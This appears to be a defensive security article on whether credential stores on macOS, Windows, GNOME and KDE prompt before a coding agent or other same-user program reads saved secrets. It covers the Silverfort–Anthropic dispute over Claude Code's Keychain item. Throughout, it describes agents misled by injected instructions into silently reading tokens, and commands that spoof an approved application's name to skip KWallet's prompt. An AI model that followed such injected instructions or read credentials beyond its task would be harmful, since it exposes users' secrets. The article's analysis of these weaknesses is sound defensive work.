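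Until then, Silverfort advises companies to monitor which programs start the `security` tool to read this item. Monitoring software can follow the chain of parent processes, which securityd ignores, and trace legitimate reads back to Claude Code. But commands that Claude Code runs for the model also trace back to it. To catch a read that the agent was tricked into making, the monitoring software would have to detect the shell between Claude Code and the `security` tool.

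### Is the silent read a flaw?

Silverfort reported the behaviour to Anthropic on 25 June 2026. Anthropic closed the report as out of scope 19 minutes later. It explained that it fully trusts processes running under the user's account, and that a Keychain ACL that distinguishes between them therefore adds no meaningful boundary.

On 2 July, Silverfort's researcher asked for a person to look at the report again. Anthropic had applied an exclusion for locally stored credentials, but the researcher argued that the real problem was a badly configured ACL and cited Claude Desktop as evidence that it was avoidable. Anthropic reviewed a draft of the article and replied on 24 July that it had no factual corrections. It kept its classification but said it was tracking a tighter ACL as a hardening improvement. This account comes from Silverfort's published timeline. Expert Insights had asked Anthropic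 for comment but had received no reply when it covered the dispute on 30 July in *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS* (2026).

The two companies agree that the disputed behaviour isn't technically a vulnerability, though Silverfort calls it a design flaw. They also agree that an attacker must already be running code as the user. They disagree about whether a prompt is worth having once that has happened.

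Expert Insights describes how hostile code in the user's account could get around a prompt, either by waiting until Claude Code uses the token or by capturing the password when the user types it into a dialog. A prompt is most useful against malware that runs once, takes what it can find and exits. An agent that follows a malicious instruction is often closer to this kind of malware, since it may run a single command and then continue its work. A prompt would at least interrupt that command, although the user might still approve the access.

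Expert Insights also points out a tension in Anthropic's position, because a company that believed the lock added nothing would have no reason to improve it. The two statements are easier to reconcile if Anthropic means that it won't promise to keep same-user processes out. It can add an obstacle that stops some attacks without agreeing to treat every bypass as a vulnerability. The comparison with Claude Desktop is strong evidence that the tighter design is practical, but weaker evidence that Anthropic once considered the boundary important, since Claude Desktop may have inherited the design from Electron.

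Anthropic doesn't appear to have announced the tighter ACL since then. Claude Code's release notes from 18 August to 10 November 2026 list no additions or changes to the Keychain item. Several releases have only the entry "Bug fixes and reliability improvements", so Anthropic could have made the change without describing it. Silverfort expected other versions to behave like 2.1.185 but had not retested them, and by late October Claude Code had reached at least version 2.1.305.

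## Why does Windows Credential Manager not ask?

Silverfort complained that Claude Code's Keychain item on the Mac trusted the wrong program. A developer can't make that mistake in Windows Credential Manager, because its credentials have no list of trusted programs. If a deployment tool saves an access token there in the usual way, any program in the owner's session can read it without ever triggering a prompt.

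### How CredRead finds a credential

CredRead is the Windows function that reads a credential by name and type. Microsoft's *CredReadA function (wincred.h)* lists four parameters, none of which identifies the calling program or can be used to request a dialog.

A program's request for a stored credential goes to LSASS, the system process that handles logons and runs the service behind Credential Manager. LSASS searches the credentials of the logon session that the program's access token belongs to. That session usually begins when the user signs in. The documented errors include a missing credential and a missing session, but none is for a user refusing access.

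An agent process started from the owner's terminal belongs to the same session, so it can request the owner's credentials, whichever program saved them. Microsoft's *CREDENTIALW structure (wincred.h)* lists what Windows records about a credential, including its name, type, user name, secret and the time of the last change. The structure has no field for which program created the credential or which programs may read it, so Credential Manager has nothing to check a caller against.

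The credential's name also gives little protection. Microsoft recommends that developers start it with their company's name, which makes it easy to guess, and any program can call another function to list the user's credentials.

A program can choose to save a credential for the current logon session only, and programs in the same user's other sessions then can't read it. Network logon sessions, which Windows creates when someone connects from another computer, have no credential set. Neither limit affects an agent that the owner starts normally after signing in.

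### Passwords that programs can use but not read

CredRead returns different data depending on the credential's type. A generic credential belongs to an application that handles its own logins, and Microsoft's *Kinds of Credentials* states that user processes can read and write it. The application decides what to store as the secret, which can be up to 2,560 bytes long. This is enough for a password, an encryption key or many kinds of access token. A token for a web service would normally go into a generic credential.

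A domain credential lets Windows itself log the user on to another computer, such as a company file server. Applications can save the password in such a credential but can't read it back. *Dumping Stored Credentials with SeTrustedCredmanAccessPrivilege* (James Forshaw, 2021) explains that LSASS returns the credential to them with the password left empty. The components that perform logons, such as Kerberos, run inside LSASS and get the password through an internal function. When the user connects to a remote desktop, these components look for a credential that matches the server's name and log the user on with it.

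A program can't easily get around this by reading the encrypted file on disk. According to Forshaw, LSASS marks the encrypted data with a system flag, and Windows then won't decrypt it for code outside LSASS, even though the file is in the user's profile and encrypted with the user's own key. An administrator can still defeat these protections.

Microsoft has gone further for domain credentials with Credential Guard, which isolates logon secrets from the rest of Windows. It doesn't cover generic credentials because, according to Microsoft's *Considerations and known issues when using Credential Guard*, the applications that use them need the password in clear text.

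An agent can still use a domain password that it can't read. If it runs a command that connects to the file server, Windows may log it on with the saved credential, and the developer sees nothing. The server name in a credential may contain a wildcard, so one credential can cover many servers, and a name that is just an asterisk covers all of them. Hiding the password prevents a program from copying it elsewhere, but it doesn't limit how programs in the session can use it through Windows.

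Users do see a password prompt if Windows hasn't kept the password. Windows doesn't keep the passwords for some domain credentials after logoff, so the first connection in a new session fails and the application asks the user for the password. Windows then uses that password for later connections. Entering it doesn't approve any particular program.

### Why the Credential Manager window does ask

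When a user opens Credential Manager from the Control Panel and clicks Show next to a saved website password, Windows asks for the account's PIN or password before displaying it. Binary Fork's *What is Windows Credential Manager?* and Pureinfotech's *How to use Credential Manager on Windows 10* both describe this prompt, which could give the impression that Credential Manager guards each password.

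The Credential Manager window makes that request, and a program that calls CredRead doesn't trigger it. The window also lists generic credentials, but according to Binary Fork it can show passwords only for website credentials. The owner therefore can't look up a saved access token there, although every program the owner runs can read it.

Browsers show a similar prompt before they reveal a password. Raymond Chen, a long-serving Windows engineer, explains in Microsoft's *The UserConsentVerifier confirms that the user is there* (2024) that the prompt stops a passer-by at an unlocked computer from reading the password off the screen. The browser already has the password and has probably just filled it in on a web page without asking, so hostile code that has taken over the browser can skip the prompt or take the password directly. The prompt in the Credential Manager window presumably serves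 the same purpose.

To make a backup through Credential Manager, the user has to press Ctrl+Alt+Del and type a password on a separate secure screen. This password encrypts the backup file and has no effect on ordinary reads. The Windows privilege behind the operation has the misleading name "Access Credential Manager as a trusted caller". According to Microsoft's document of the same name, it covers only backup and restore, and Windows assigns it only to its own logon program. An administrator can't use it to specify which programs may read credentials.

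Attackers have exploited this lack of a prompt for years. MITRE's *Credentials from Password Stores* (2020), part of a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists 14 hacking groups, campaigns and tools that have collected credentials from Credential Manager. It recommends only one preventive measure, a setting that stops Windows from saving network credentials.

### How DPAPI encrypts data without asking for a password

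Credential Manager encrypts its files with DPAPI, the Windows Data Protection API, which other programs can also use directly. A program gives DPAPI data and gets back an encrypted block, which it can store anywhere. NAI Labs' *Windows Data Protection* (2001) describes how DPAPI worked in Windows XP. The algorithms below date from that time, but current Windows documentation still describes a session key that depends on the user's logon credentials.

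1. When the user logs on with a password, Windows computes a SHA-1 hash of it. It puts the hash and 16 random bytes through PBKDF2, a deliberately slow function, with at least 4,000 repetitions. The result is an encryption key.
2. DPAPI generates a master key of 512 random bits, encrypts it with the key from the first step, and saves it in the user's profile.
3. For each piece of data, DPAPI generates another 16 random bytes and derives a session key from them and the master key.
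4. The session key encrypts the data, and DPAPI then discards it. The encrypted block contains the random bytes and the master key's identifier, so DPAPI can derive the same session key again later.

The third step has room for two optional ingredients. If *M* is the master key and *r* the random bytes, the session key is

*K* = derive( hash(*r*, *M*), *e*, *p* )

where *e* is a value supplied by the program, which Microsoft calls optional entropy, and *p* is an extra password from the user. Most of what DPAPI can do to keep one program out of another's data depends on these two values. If a program uses neither, everything needed for decryption comes from the encrypted block and the user's logon.

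The user has already logged on by the time an agent starts work, so DPAPI can decrypt the data without asking for anything. As with other stores, the encryption keeps out thieves and other users, but another program running under the same account can get the data decrypted as easily as the program that encrypted it. NAI Labs called this "a small drawback" of using the logon password.

Windows decrypts a token that a tool saved three years ago without a prompt, just as it does one saved this morning. DPAPI creates a new master key every three months, but it keeps the old ones so that old data remains readable, and it re-encrypts them when the user changes their password.

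When a program uses optional entropy, it supplies the value itself, and no dialog appears. A program that used entropy to encrypt data must supply the same value to decrypt it, according to Microsoft's *CryptUnprotectData function (dpapi.h)*. This is some obstacle to other programs, which must first find out the value. However, the original program has to keep the value somewhere, often in its own code or a settings file, and the user's other programs can usually read both, including coding agents, which routinely read such files.

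A developer could have the application ask the user for a password and pass it to DPAPI as entropy. The user then has to enter the password, but the prompt comes from the application. DPAPI treats the password like any other entropy value.

### Is there a boundary to cross?

Microsoft doesn't regard the silent read as a defect. Chen defends it in *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (Microsoft, 2023), a response to two vulnerability reports. The first reporter complained that a program had saved passwords in Credential Manager without encrypting them first, so the user's other programs could read them. The second wanted Windows to require administrator rights for reading saved passwords.

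Chen argues that Credential Manager is meant to keep one user's passwords from other users. When a process running as a user requests a password that user saved, the password goes to someone entitled to it, so the read crosses no security boundary.

Chen compares this to a bank whose customer, hypnotised by a film villain, withdraws all their money and hands it to the villain. The bank did its job by checking that the right person was at the counter, and nothing looked suspicious. Adding a secret question wouldn't help, because the hypnotised customer still knows the answer.

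Chen also rejects the suggested remedies. A program that encrypts its passwords before saving them must also be able to decrypt them, so an attacker can copy its decryption routine or pause the program just after it has decrypted a password. If administrator rights were required, people would have to call an administrator whenever they wanted to use their own saved passwords.

Some readers objected that the Windows model was outdated. Android and iOS keep each app's data away from other apps, so running an app doesn't mean trusting it with everything. Chen replied that Windows does something similar for one class of apps, and that people who want this protection can use only those apps. Another reader didn't want this isolation and expected to be able to open their own data with any program they chose.

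Chen was writing about attackers who could already run code as the user. The case of an agent is less clear, because the user started it deliberately but didn't choose each command it runs.

Much of the argument still applies when a language model, rather than a criminal, chooses the command. Windows can't distinguish the agent's requests that the user would have wanted from those the user wouldn't. Encrypting a password before saving it wouldn't keep it from an agent that can run the original program or read its code.

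The bank story fits an agent less well. In the story, the villain controls the customer completely, and the customer can answer any question the real person could. An agent is more like an assistant whom the customer has sent to the bank with a card and a list of errands, to which a stranger may have added a line. If the bank phoned the customer before paying out a large sum, it would have a fair chance of catching the extra line. A presence check is a secret question that the agent normally can't answer, because it has no fingerprint and doesn't know the user's PIN unless someone has told it.

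Chen concludes that people who let someone run arbitrary programs under their identity "have handed over control of everything tied to your identity". This accurately describes what Windows permits, but it is much less convincing as a description of what the user agreed to. A developer who asks an agent to fix a layout problem has not, in any ordinary sense, agreed to let it read the company's database password.

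Chen is right that reading a credential without a prompt isn't a vulnerability, but a prompt could still interrupt a misled agent, as it could on macOS. Chen's argument also doesn't apply if the agent runs under a separate account, because Credential Manager keeps accounts apart.

The strongest reason for leaving out the prompt may be that users would see it too often. A mail program that checks for messages every few minutes, for example, would trigger a dialog each time it needed its password. macOS avoids this by recording which programs the user has approved. Windows would need a similar record and a reliable way to identify the program making each request.

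### Windows features that do ask, or do check the caller

Windows has several features that show a prompt or distinguish between programs. None of them changes how CredRead treats a generic credential.

| Feature | Who turns it on | What a person sees | Does it distinguish programs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPAPI's prompt option | The developer, when encrypting the data | A dialog, with a password request at the High setting | No |
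| Strong protection for private keys | An administrator | Nothing, a prompt at first use, or a password request at every use | No |
| A Windows Hello key | The developer | A request for a face, fingerprint or PIN | Apparently not among ordinary desktop programs |
| Separate lockers for apps | Windows | Nothing | Only for apps in a restricted environment called an AppContainer |
| Chrome's app-bound encryption | Google | Nothing | Yes |

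DPAPI's prompt option uses the second optional ingredient of the session key. When a program encrypts data with this option, a dialog lets the user choose Medium security, which is the default, or High. High requires an additional password, and DPAPI can't derive the session key without it. Medium adds no secret to the calculation, so the dialog seems to be the only protection it adds.

A program can't avoid the dialog by leaving out the prompt option when it decrypts. Microsoft still documents that Windows enforces the prompt settings chosen by the program that encrypted the data. If the caller forbids a dialog, decryption fails. The weakness is that the calling program supplies the prompt's text, so an agent's command could presumably show any description of itself.

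Strong protection for private keys covers keys such as those used to sign email, but not the passwords in Credential Manager. Microsoft's *System cryptography* describes a policy with three levels for Windows 10 and 11. At the lowest level, a program can use a key without any input from the user. At the middle level, Windows prompts the user when a program first uses the key, so an agent's later uses could be silent. At the highest level, the user types a password every time a program uses the key, and Microsoft wants this password to differ from the logon password.

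Windows leaves the policy undefined by default. Microsoft recommends the highest level but admits that some organisations will find it too much work, since users have to type the password for every signed message they send. The policy is still in use. Anything below the highest level fails a security checklist for Windows Server 2025 reproduced in EventSentry's *Microsoft Windows Server 2025*.

Windows Hello, the system for signing in with a face, fingerprint or PIN, can protect a secret properly if a developer builds it into an application. Microsoft's *Windows Hello* explains that the application has Windows create a pair of keys, and the private one stays in the computer's security chip, the TPM, if there is one. When the application needs a signature, Windows asks the user for a PIN or a biometric check, then returns the signature without giving the application the private key.

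Developers can also use Windows Hello for a much weaker check. UserConsentVerifier, which is behind the browser prompt that Chen discussed, only reports whether the user passed. The secret may be in a generic credential or an ordinary DPAPI blob, where another program can read it without calling UserConsentVerifier. The dialogs look similar, so users can't tell whether they are releasing a key or only passing a check that the application chose to add.

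Even the stronger form doesn't clearly separate one desktop program from another. According to Microsoft's guide, an application can never use another application's keys. But Prudchenko (2026) reported in *What is the security boundary of Windows Hello KeyCredentialManager credentials* that a second program under the same account could request a key by name and use it once the user approved the Windows Hello prompt. A moderator on Microsoft's forum thought this was probably expected for ordinary desktop programs, and that packaging an application so that Windows can identify it might change the result. The guide's statement may hold only for packaged applications.

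That leaves the decision to the person at the prompt, who has little information. In *Undocumented usage of nCrypt API for Microsoft Passport Key Storage Provider*, a developer complains that the message is always "For security, an application needs to verify your identity", which doesn't name the application. If an agent's command requested a password manager's key while the user was working in the password manager, the user would have no reason to be suspicious. An agent can't get past this prompt alone, but a distracted user might well approve the request.

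Windows also has separate credential lockers for apps that run in an AppContainer, as many Microsoft Store apps do. According to Microsoft's *PasswordVault Class*, such an app can open only its own locker, but ordinary desktop programs can open all of the user's lockers, including those that belong to AppContainer apps. A shell command, or an agent that runs as an ordinary desktop program, can therefore read a Store app's passwords without a prompt.

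Chrome comes closest to the macOS approach. Google (2024) pointed out that DPAPI doesn't protect Chrome's data from malicious programs running as the logged-in user, and introduced app-bound encryption in Chrome 127 for Windows. Chrome installs a service that runs with system privileges. When Chrome encrypts a cookie, the service includes Chrome's identity in the encrypted data. When a program later requests decryption, the service refuses unless that program's identity matches the one in the data. Google began with cookies and planned to add passwords and payment data.

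Google compared the design to the macOS Keychain, but the design lacks the Keychain's access prompt. If an agent ran a script that tried to decrypt Chrome's cookies, the script would get an error, and Chrome would record the failed check in the Windows event log. The user would see no dialog, as with the data protection keychain on macOS.

Google never presented the service as a complete barrier. Malware that gains system privileges or inserts code into Chrome can still get the data, though antivirus software can notice either action more easily than a plain DPAPI call. Kaspersky's *New VoidStealer Trojan bypasses Chrome’s stored data protection* reports that attackers found ways around the protection almost immediately and have kept finding new ones as Google patched the old ones, most recently in March 2026.

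Google and Chen both accept that Windows lets a user's programs read that user's data. Google decided that a check on the caller was still worth building because it makes theft harder and more conspicuous. But the service protects only Chrome's own data. A developer who wanted the same protection for a deployment tool's token would have to write and install another privileged service, which is far more work than a single call to Credential Manager.

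## What does a GNOME keyring unlocked at login hand out?

GNOME Keyring gives any program in the owner's session any secret it requests, as long as the keyring holding that secret is unlocked. Like Credential Manager, it has no list of approved programs, but it can be locked while its owner is logged in, which Credential Manager cannot. A request for a locked secret can bring up an unlock prompt. GNOME Keyring had access prompts similar to those on macOS until its developers removed them in 2010.

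### What the Secret Service lets a store ask

A program that wants a secret connects to the session bus and opens what Walter and Leupold call a session. This is a channel for transferring secrets between that program and the store, separate from the user's desktop session, and it closes when the program disconnects. The two sides can agree on an encryption key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which each sends the other a public number and both compute the same secret value. They then encrypt each password in transit with 128-bit AES. They can instead choose "plain", which uses no encryption.

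This encryption keeps readable passwords out of caches and the swap file, the disk space Linux uses when memory runs short. It doesn't check which program is at the other end. Any program on the bus can open a session, and according to the specification, the encryption won't withstand an active attack.

When a request requires user input, such as the password for a locked collection, the store returns a prompt object, which represents a dialog that has not yet appeared. The program then has the store show the dialog. After the user answers, the store completes the original request and reports the result. Only some requests can lead to a prompt object.

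| Request | Can the store reply with a prompt object? |
|---|---|
| Create a collection or an item | Yes |
| Delete a collection or an item | Yes |
| Unlock or lock a collection or an item | Yes |
| Search for items | No |
| Read one secret, or several at once | No |
| Replace the secret in an item | No |

A store can therefore use a prompt object to ask the user before a program deletes a password, but not before a program reads one. It could still prompt for every read by keeping items locked, so that each read begins with an unlock request. The specification lets a store unlock an item for a single program and lock it again at any time, for any reason, and warns programs never to assume that an item is still unlocked.

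Unlocking one item in GNOME Keyring unlocks the whole collection that contains it, according to manpagez's *Locking and unlocking*, a guide to the libsecret library that many programs use to request stored secrets.

### From the login screen to an open keyring

Linux handles logins through PAM (Pluggable Authentication Modules), which runs a series of modules when someone logs in. One module checks the password, and another, which belongs to GNOME Keyring, uses the same password to unlock the keyring.

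1. The user types the account password at the login screen, and PAM checks it.
2. GNOME Keyring's module passes the password to the keyring daemon, the background process that runs the store. A 2010 bug report on GNOME's tracker reproduces this step by starting the daemon in a login mode with the password as its input.
3. The daemon turns the password into a key and opens the login keyring.
4. The desktop starts, and the daemon begins to answer requests on the session bus.

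The user only has to type the password at the login screen to unlock the keyring. It is still open when an agent process starts an hour later, so the process's first read doesn't trigger a prompt. The second read doesn't either, although the store hasn't saved any approval.

The specification advises programs without special requirements to use the default collection, which on a GNOME desktop is usually the login keyring. A 2018 report on GNOME's issue tracker lists Chrome, GNOME Online Accounts and NetworkManager, which handles Wi-Fi connections, among the programs that keep credentials in GNOME Keyring. If a deployment tool saves its token in the default collection, an agent sent to fetch that token could also read the other credentials stored there.

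### When the unlock prompt does appear

The daemon needs the keyring's password. If the login didn't supply it, the user gets an unlock prompt the first time a program needs something from the keyring.

**Automatic login** leaves the keyring locked because nobody types a password for PAM to pass on. In the 2008 Launchpad report *seahorse shows passwords without verification*, an Ubuntu user with automatic login describes having to enter the keyring password after starting the computer because the network program needed the Wi-Fi password. The reason for the prompt hasn't changed since then. Entering the password to get Wi-Fi also opens the keyring to an agent.

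**Fingerprint login** should lead to the same prompt, because a fingerprint match gives the daemon no password from which to derive a key.

**A changed password** is a problem only if the keyring's password doesn't change with it. When a user changes the account password in the normal way, PAM can change the keyring's password too. GNOME's release notes mention this step in connection with a bug fix. If an administrator resets a forgotten password, PAM presumably can't do this, because it needs the old password to open the keyring. After the next login, the keyring then stays locked until the user enters the old password at the prompt.

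**A separate keyring** with its own password stays locked at login, and GNOME's FAQ suggests using one for more sensitive passwords. But Walter (2010) announced in *gnome-keyring 2.29.5* that the daemon could look up the passwords of other collections in the login keyring. If the owner has saved the separate keyring's password there, the daemon can open that keyring without a prompt. Otherwise the user gets a prompt, and entering the correct password once keeps the keyring open until something locks it again.

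The unlock prompt may not help the user identify the program that triggered it. The program can pass a window identifier so that the dialog appears attached to its window, but the specification has no field for the program's name or why it needs the secret. A command that an agent runs in the background has no window, so the user might see only a request for the keyring password.

### Does locking the screen lock the keyring?

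Locking the screen probably doesn't lock the keyring, although GNOME's documents suggest it does. GNOME's security philosophy lists "discarding all secrets when your computer is locked" among the steps that GNOME Keyring takes, but admits that the software isn't perfect in this regard. Ubuntu's security FAQ, as quoted in the 2018 report, said that the screensaver closed the PAM session, all the keyrings locked, and the login keyring opened again when the user returned and typed the password. The person who filed the report tried to read the keyring and found that it stayed open until the user logged out or shut down the computer.

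Suspending the computer hasn't reliably locked the keyring either. Weimer (2013) told a security mailing list that Fedora 17 kept the keys in memory through suspend and hibernation. GNOME's FAQ contradicts itself on suspend. One answer says the keyring locks automatically, while another tells users to turn on a setting. The FAQ does say that switching to another user leaves the keyring unlocked.

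All this evidence is at least eight years old, and a current release might behave differently. Until someone shows that it does, a developer who locks the screen and leaves an agent running overnight should assume the agent can still read the keyring.

### The dispute over CVE-2018-19358

The 2018 report, listed in the public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2018-19358, describes a small program that requested stored logins through the Secret Service and received them. It didn't need administrator rights or have to spy on other windows. The reporter concluded that the keyring was no better than a plain text file. That is a fair description of what a program inside the session can get, although the keyring does protect logins from thieves and other users.

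The reporter proposed a policy file for D-Bus, the message system behind the session bus. It would have blocked requests to read a secret unless they came from named programs, such as GNOME's keyring viewer, Seahorse.

Pardo (2018) opened a matching entry, *CVE-2018-19358 gnome-keyring*, in Red Hat's bug tracker, where developers argued about whether there was anything to fix. Debarshi Ray called the report invalid. Any program can already upload the user's private SSH keys, which developers use to log in to servers, and Ray saw no difference between that and reading the keyring. Riccardo Schirone replied that people should protect those keys with a passphrase, which makes a stolen key file useless. Ray answered that not everyone does, and that photographs and bank statements are just as sensitive.

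Schirone closed the entry as "not a bug" on 10 December 2018 but didn't fully agree with Ray. Schirone still considered it a security issue, but in the design of the Linux desktop rather than in GNOME Keyring. Schirone also rejected the proposed policy file, because one program can identify itself on the bus as another.

Organisations that rate security flaws disagreed about this one as well.

| Organisation | Rating |
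|---|---|
| NVD, the US government's vulnerability database | 7.8 out of 10 |
| Red Hat | 5.5 out of 10 |
| Ubuntu | Low priority |

Red Hat's *CVE-2018-19358* shows how its score differs from NVD's. Both rate the attack as local, easy and very damaging to confidentiality, but NVD's score also includes serious damage to the system's integrity and availability, while Red Hat's includes none. Red Hat's score fits the demonstration better, because the program only read passwords. Ubuntu's *CVE-2018-19358* (2018) lists several long-term releases, including 24.04, as "Not affected". This label probably reflects a decision not to count the behaviour as a flaw. A note on the same page warns that GNOME's developers may call it intentional.

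The catalogue entry includes the developers' formal reply. Under their security model, untrusted applications must not have access to the user's session bus socket, through which programs connect to the bus.

An agent that a developer starts in an ordinary terminal can normally use the desktop session's bus, because the terminal belongs to that session. Under the keyring developers' rule, this access makes the agent a trusted application, even if its owner hasn't considered whether to trust it. An owner who doesn't trust the agent that far made a mistake by starting it there.

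The rule is consistent, and it resembles Chen's defence of Credential Manager. It suits agents poorly because it requires one decision about the whole program before it has done anything. A developer may trust the agent's harness but not every command the model writes. To follow the rule, the developer would have to run the agent, or at least its commands, somewhere that can't reach the keyring. A reply quoted on ArchWiki points to Flatpak, a packaging system that filters an application's access to the bus, but few people start terminal programs that way.

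### Why GNOME dropped its access prompts

Earlier versions of GNOME Keyring prompted the user about individual programs. GNOME's old developer guide, which survives in a CentOS code repository, describes an access control list on every item. If a program that wasn't on the list requested the item, a dialog let the user deny the request or choose "Allow Once" or "Allow Always". The dialog appeared even when the keyring was unlocked.

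Some users thought the dialog was too weak. In 2008, one complained on GNOME's bug tracker that it required only a click, so anyone who sat down at an unattended computer could open Seahorse and read the passwords. The user said the Mac handled this better because it required typing the keychain password first.

Others thought it appeared too often. Mouette (2009), in *Whitelist some directories for the ask dialog*, called it very annoying and reported that some Linux distributions had removed it altogether. Debian had chosen a compromise that approved every program in the two main directories for installed software. Stef Walter, GNOME Keyring's developer and one of the two authors of the Secret Service specification, replied that this showed why lists based on a program's location don't work. The interpreters for Python, Java and Ruby are in those directories too, so Debian's rule approved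 every script that anyone ran with them. (PowerShell's tokens on the Mac have the same weakness.)

By then Walter had already deleted the code. Walter (2010) announced the change in *Summary of changes in gnome-keyring for 2.30*, writing that the prompts had "almost no security value at all" and that nearly every distribution was already removing them. The announcement also lists unfinished replacements, including a way to unlock the keyring for one application at a time, which GNOME Keyring never adopted as its normal behaviour.

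Walter (2011) explained this more fully on the project's mailing list, after Elena Reshetova asked whether users could control which applications read which secrets. The main obstacle was telling applications apart, both while they are running and after every restart, reinstallation and upgrade. Linux treats two programs that look different to the user as just two processes. A file path doesn't reliably identify even a compiled program, because whoever starts the program can make it load other code, so hostile code could run under an approved program's name.

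The dialog was also vulnerable because most Linux desktops at the time used X, a display system that let applications in the same session access each other's windows and impersonate each other. A hostile program could capture the master password as the user typed it. Walter did not oppose per-application control, but thought the prompts would be "security theater" unless the rest of the desktop changed first.

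macOS tells applications apart by their code signatures, and GNOME's security philosophy names application signing among the things that Linux desktops would need, along with a trustworthy way to display prompts.

Ubuntu considered bringing the lists back for some programs. *Application Confinement (Gnome-Keyring)* (Deslauriers, 2012) outlined a design that relied on AppArmor, a Linux system for restricting what a program can do. When a program requested a secret, GNOME Keyring would check with AppArmor whether the program was confined. A confined program could read only the secrets it had saved itself, while an unconfined one could read everything, as before. Ubuntu's developers postponed all the work. The plan wouldn't have restricted an agent in an ordinary terminal, because the agent would have been unconfined.

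Some of the old objections are now weaker. KDE's Plasma 6.8 has dropped X desktop sessions in favour of the newer Wayland system, according to Linuxiac's *Fedora Linux 45 Officially Released, This Is What’s New* (2026), and Wayland isolates applications' windows from one another much better. Fedora 45 also limits a program's ability to inspect another program belonging to the same user. Schirone had cited that ability as a reason that guarding the keyring alone would achieve little. The limit may not protect programmers much, because Fedora allows full debugging again on machines with the appropriate development tools. Linux desktops still have no general equivalent of the signatures that the Mac uses to identify ordinary programs.

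### GNOME Keyring and its replacement in 2026

Fedora 45, released on 3 November 2026, replaces both GNOME Keyring and KDE's KWallet with oo7. *Announcing Fedora Linux 45 Beta* (Moloney, 2026) had announced the change in September. KDE also wants to replace its old wallet system, and *KWallet, SecretService, oo7* (Martin, 2026) describes the work to connect oo7 to the Plasma desktop. GNOME Keyring remains in use elsewhere, and Debian's stable release still packages it.

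In the forum discussion of Fedora's *F45 Change Proposal* (2026), one commenter objected to replacing a store that had taken years to harden with one whose developers had used Claude Code to write parts of it. One of the people responsible for the change shared some of this discomfort but thought Fedora had little choice, because GNOME OS, GNOME's own test system, had already switched and GNOME Keyring seemed likely to end up without a maintainer.

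The move to oo7 hasn't always gone smoothly. It is supposed to import existing keyrings automatically, but the new daemon didn't start after a tester upgraded to the beta of Silverblue, a version of Fedora with a read-only system. The Vivaldi browser showed an error, and the saved desktop-sharing login was missing. In October another tester found a warning that oo7 couldn't lock its memory, so secrets might end up in the swap file, which weakens the protection against someone who later gets hold of the disk.

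*Replace gnome-keyring-daemon with oo7-daemon* (bilelmoussaoui, 2026) presents oo7 as a full drop-in replacement that also works with PAM. The login password still unlocks the keyring, and Fedora expects users to notice hardly any difference. None of the published plans mentions an access prompt for ordinary programs, so an agent in a terminal can most likely read an unlocked oo7 keyring as silently as it could read GNOME's.

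oo7's supporters do want finer control eventually. Gompa, Valentini and Lind (2026), in *oo7 Secrets Service Provider*, give "scoped authorization" as a reason for the switch, meaning that a program could have permission to use some secrets and not others. Their main example is sandboxed applications, which the system can already tell apart. They don't explain how the same control would work for a command in a terminal.

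oo7 could also remove some of the remaining unlock prompts. According to Lib.rs' *oo7-server* (2026), the daemon can obtain the keyring's password from an encrypted file that systemd, the program that manages Linux services, opens for it. This requires systemd 258 or newer, and someone has to set it up. The keyring could then open after an automatic or fingerprint login without anyone typing a password.

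## Do KWallet and KeePassXC ask for each program?

KWallet can ask the user to approve each application, as GNOME Keyring did until 2010. However, KWallet checks a name that the application itself supplies, so a program can give the name of one the user has already approved. KeePassXC, a password manager that can replace either store, identifies the program file behind each request. When the user turns on its Secret Service integration, KeePassXC asks by default before releasing an entry.

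### Opening a wallet and approving an application

A wallet usually opens at login in much the same way as a GNOME keyring. In KDE's source code, the wallet daemon receives a hash from PAM and uses it to open the user's local wallet. This only works if the wallet and the account have the same password, and according to ArchWiki, logging in doesn't open any other wallets. KWallet can close a wallet when the last application stops using it, so the next application that needs it triggers an unlock prompt.

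KWallet has a setting, "Prompt when an application accesses a wallet", that makes it ask before an application the user hasn't yet approved can access a wallet, even if the wallet is already open. The KDE forum post *Saner defaults for KWallet* praises the choice between "Allow Once" and "Allow Always" but notes that an approved program can read the entire wallet. On macOS, "Always Allow" covers one item, whereas a KWallet user who approves a deployment tool so that it can fetch its own token also lets it read the Wi-Fi password and anything else in that wallet.

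The setting was on by default in 2013, according to KDE's *Make "Prompt on access" kwalletd setting apply in more situations* (2013), but it applied only to wallets that were already open. The proposal would extend it to all wallet access, so that distributions such as Kubuntu and Netrunner could turn the prompts off and keep KWallet mostly out of sight. The setting's current name suggests that KDE made the change.

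The default seems to have changed since then, at least on some systems. The forum post, written after the release of Plasma 6, is a request for KDE to turn the prompt on by default. In another thread, *KWallet Security Model (Access Control and Isolation)*, a user reports that any application seems able to read any other's secrets unless the owner changes something. An agent's first read from an open wallet therefore probably triggers no prompt on many KDE desktops.

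When the prompt does appear, the user may not learn much from it. In *explain what part of kde wants to access wallet*, anka (2013) complained about a dialog at login that began "KDE has requested access to the open wallet". KDE consists of dozens of programs, and the dialog didn't identify which one was requesting access or why. Another report on KDE's bug tracker describes a prompt that appeared when a user installed a Python package with pip. The user couldn't tell what pip would do with the wallet if they clicked Allow. A developer whose agent installs packages could face the same question.

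### A name that the program supplies

An application that opens a wallet through KWallet's own interface sends its name with the request. In Debian's *kwalletd.h*, from an older KWallet release, the caller gives the function for opening a wallet the wallet's name, a window identifier and an `appid`, which is the application's name. Python's keyring library still worked this way in version 25.7.0. According to Debian's *kwallet.py*, it sends its own `appid` when it opens a wallet and when it reads or removes entries.

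KDE's developers have known about this weakness since at least 2008, when one of them pointed out on a mailing list that anyone could send a message with a fake name. Verner (2008), in *[PATCH] Kwallet optional owner based access control*, replied that a program didn't need a fake name. KWallet kept its list of approved applications in a configuration file, which almost any program the user ran could edit. Verner suggested moving the list into the encrypted wallet.

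KDE apparently didn't do so for years, if at all. In *authorizedappmodel.cpp* (Rusu, 2013), KWallet's management program still saves the approved applications under "Auto Allow" in the settings file. A forum user, mwcEDK, later found the list of approved applications empty after moving from KDE 4 to KDE 5, and traced this to the missing "Auto Allow" section. On macOS, by comparison, a program needs the keychain's password to edit an item's partition list.

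KWallet's prompt still has some value with programs that give their real names. If an agent installs a new tool that requests a password in the ordinary way, the developer sees an unfamiliar name and can refuse. But a command written to avoid the prompt could give the name of an approved application, and no dialog would appear. In KDE's *System of applications autorisation in kwallet*, Michael Leupold, who later co-wrote the Secret Service specification, called the wallet daemon "pretty insecure once it's opened".

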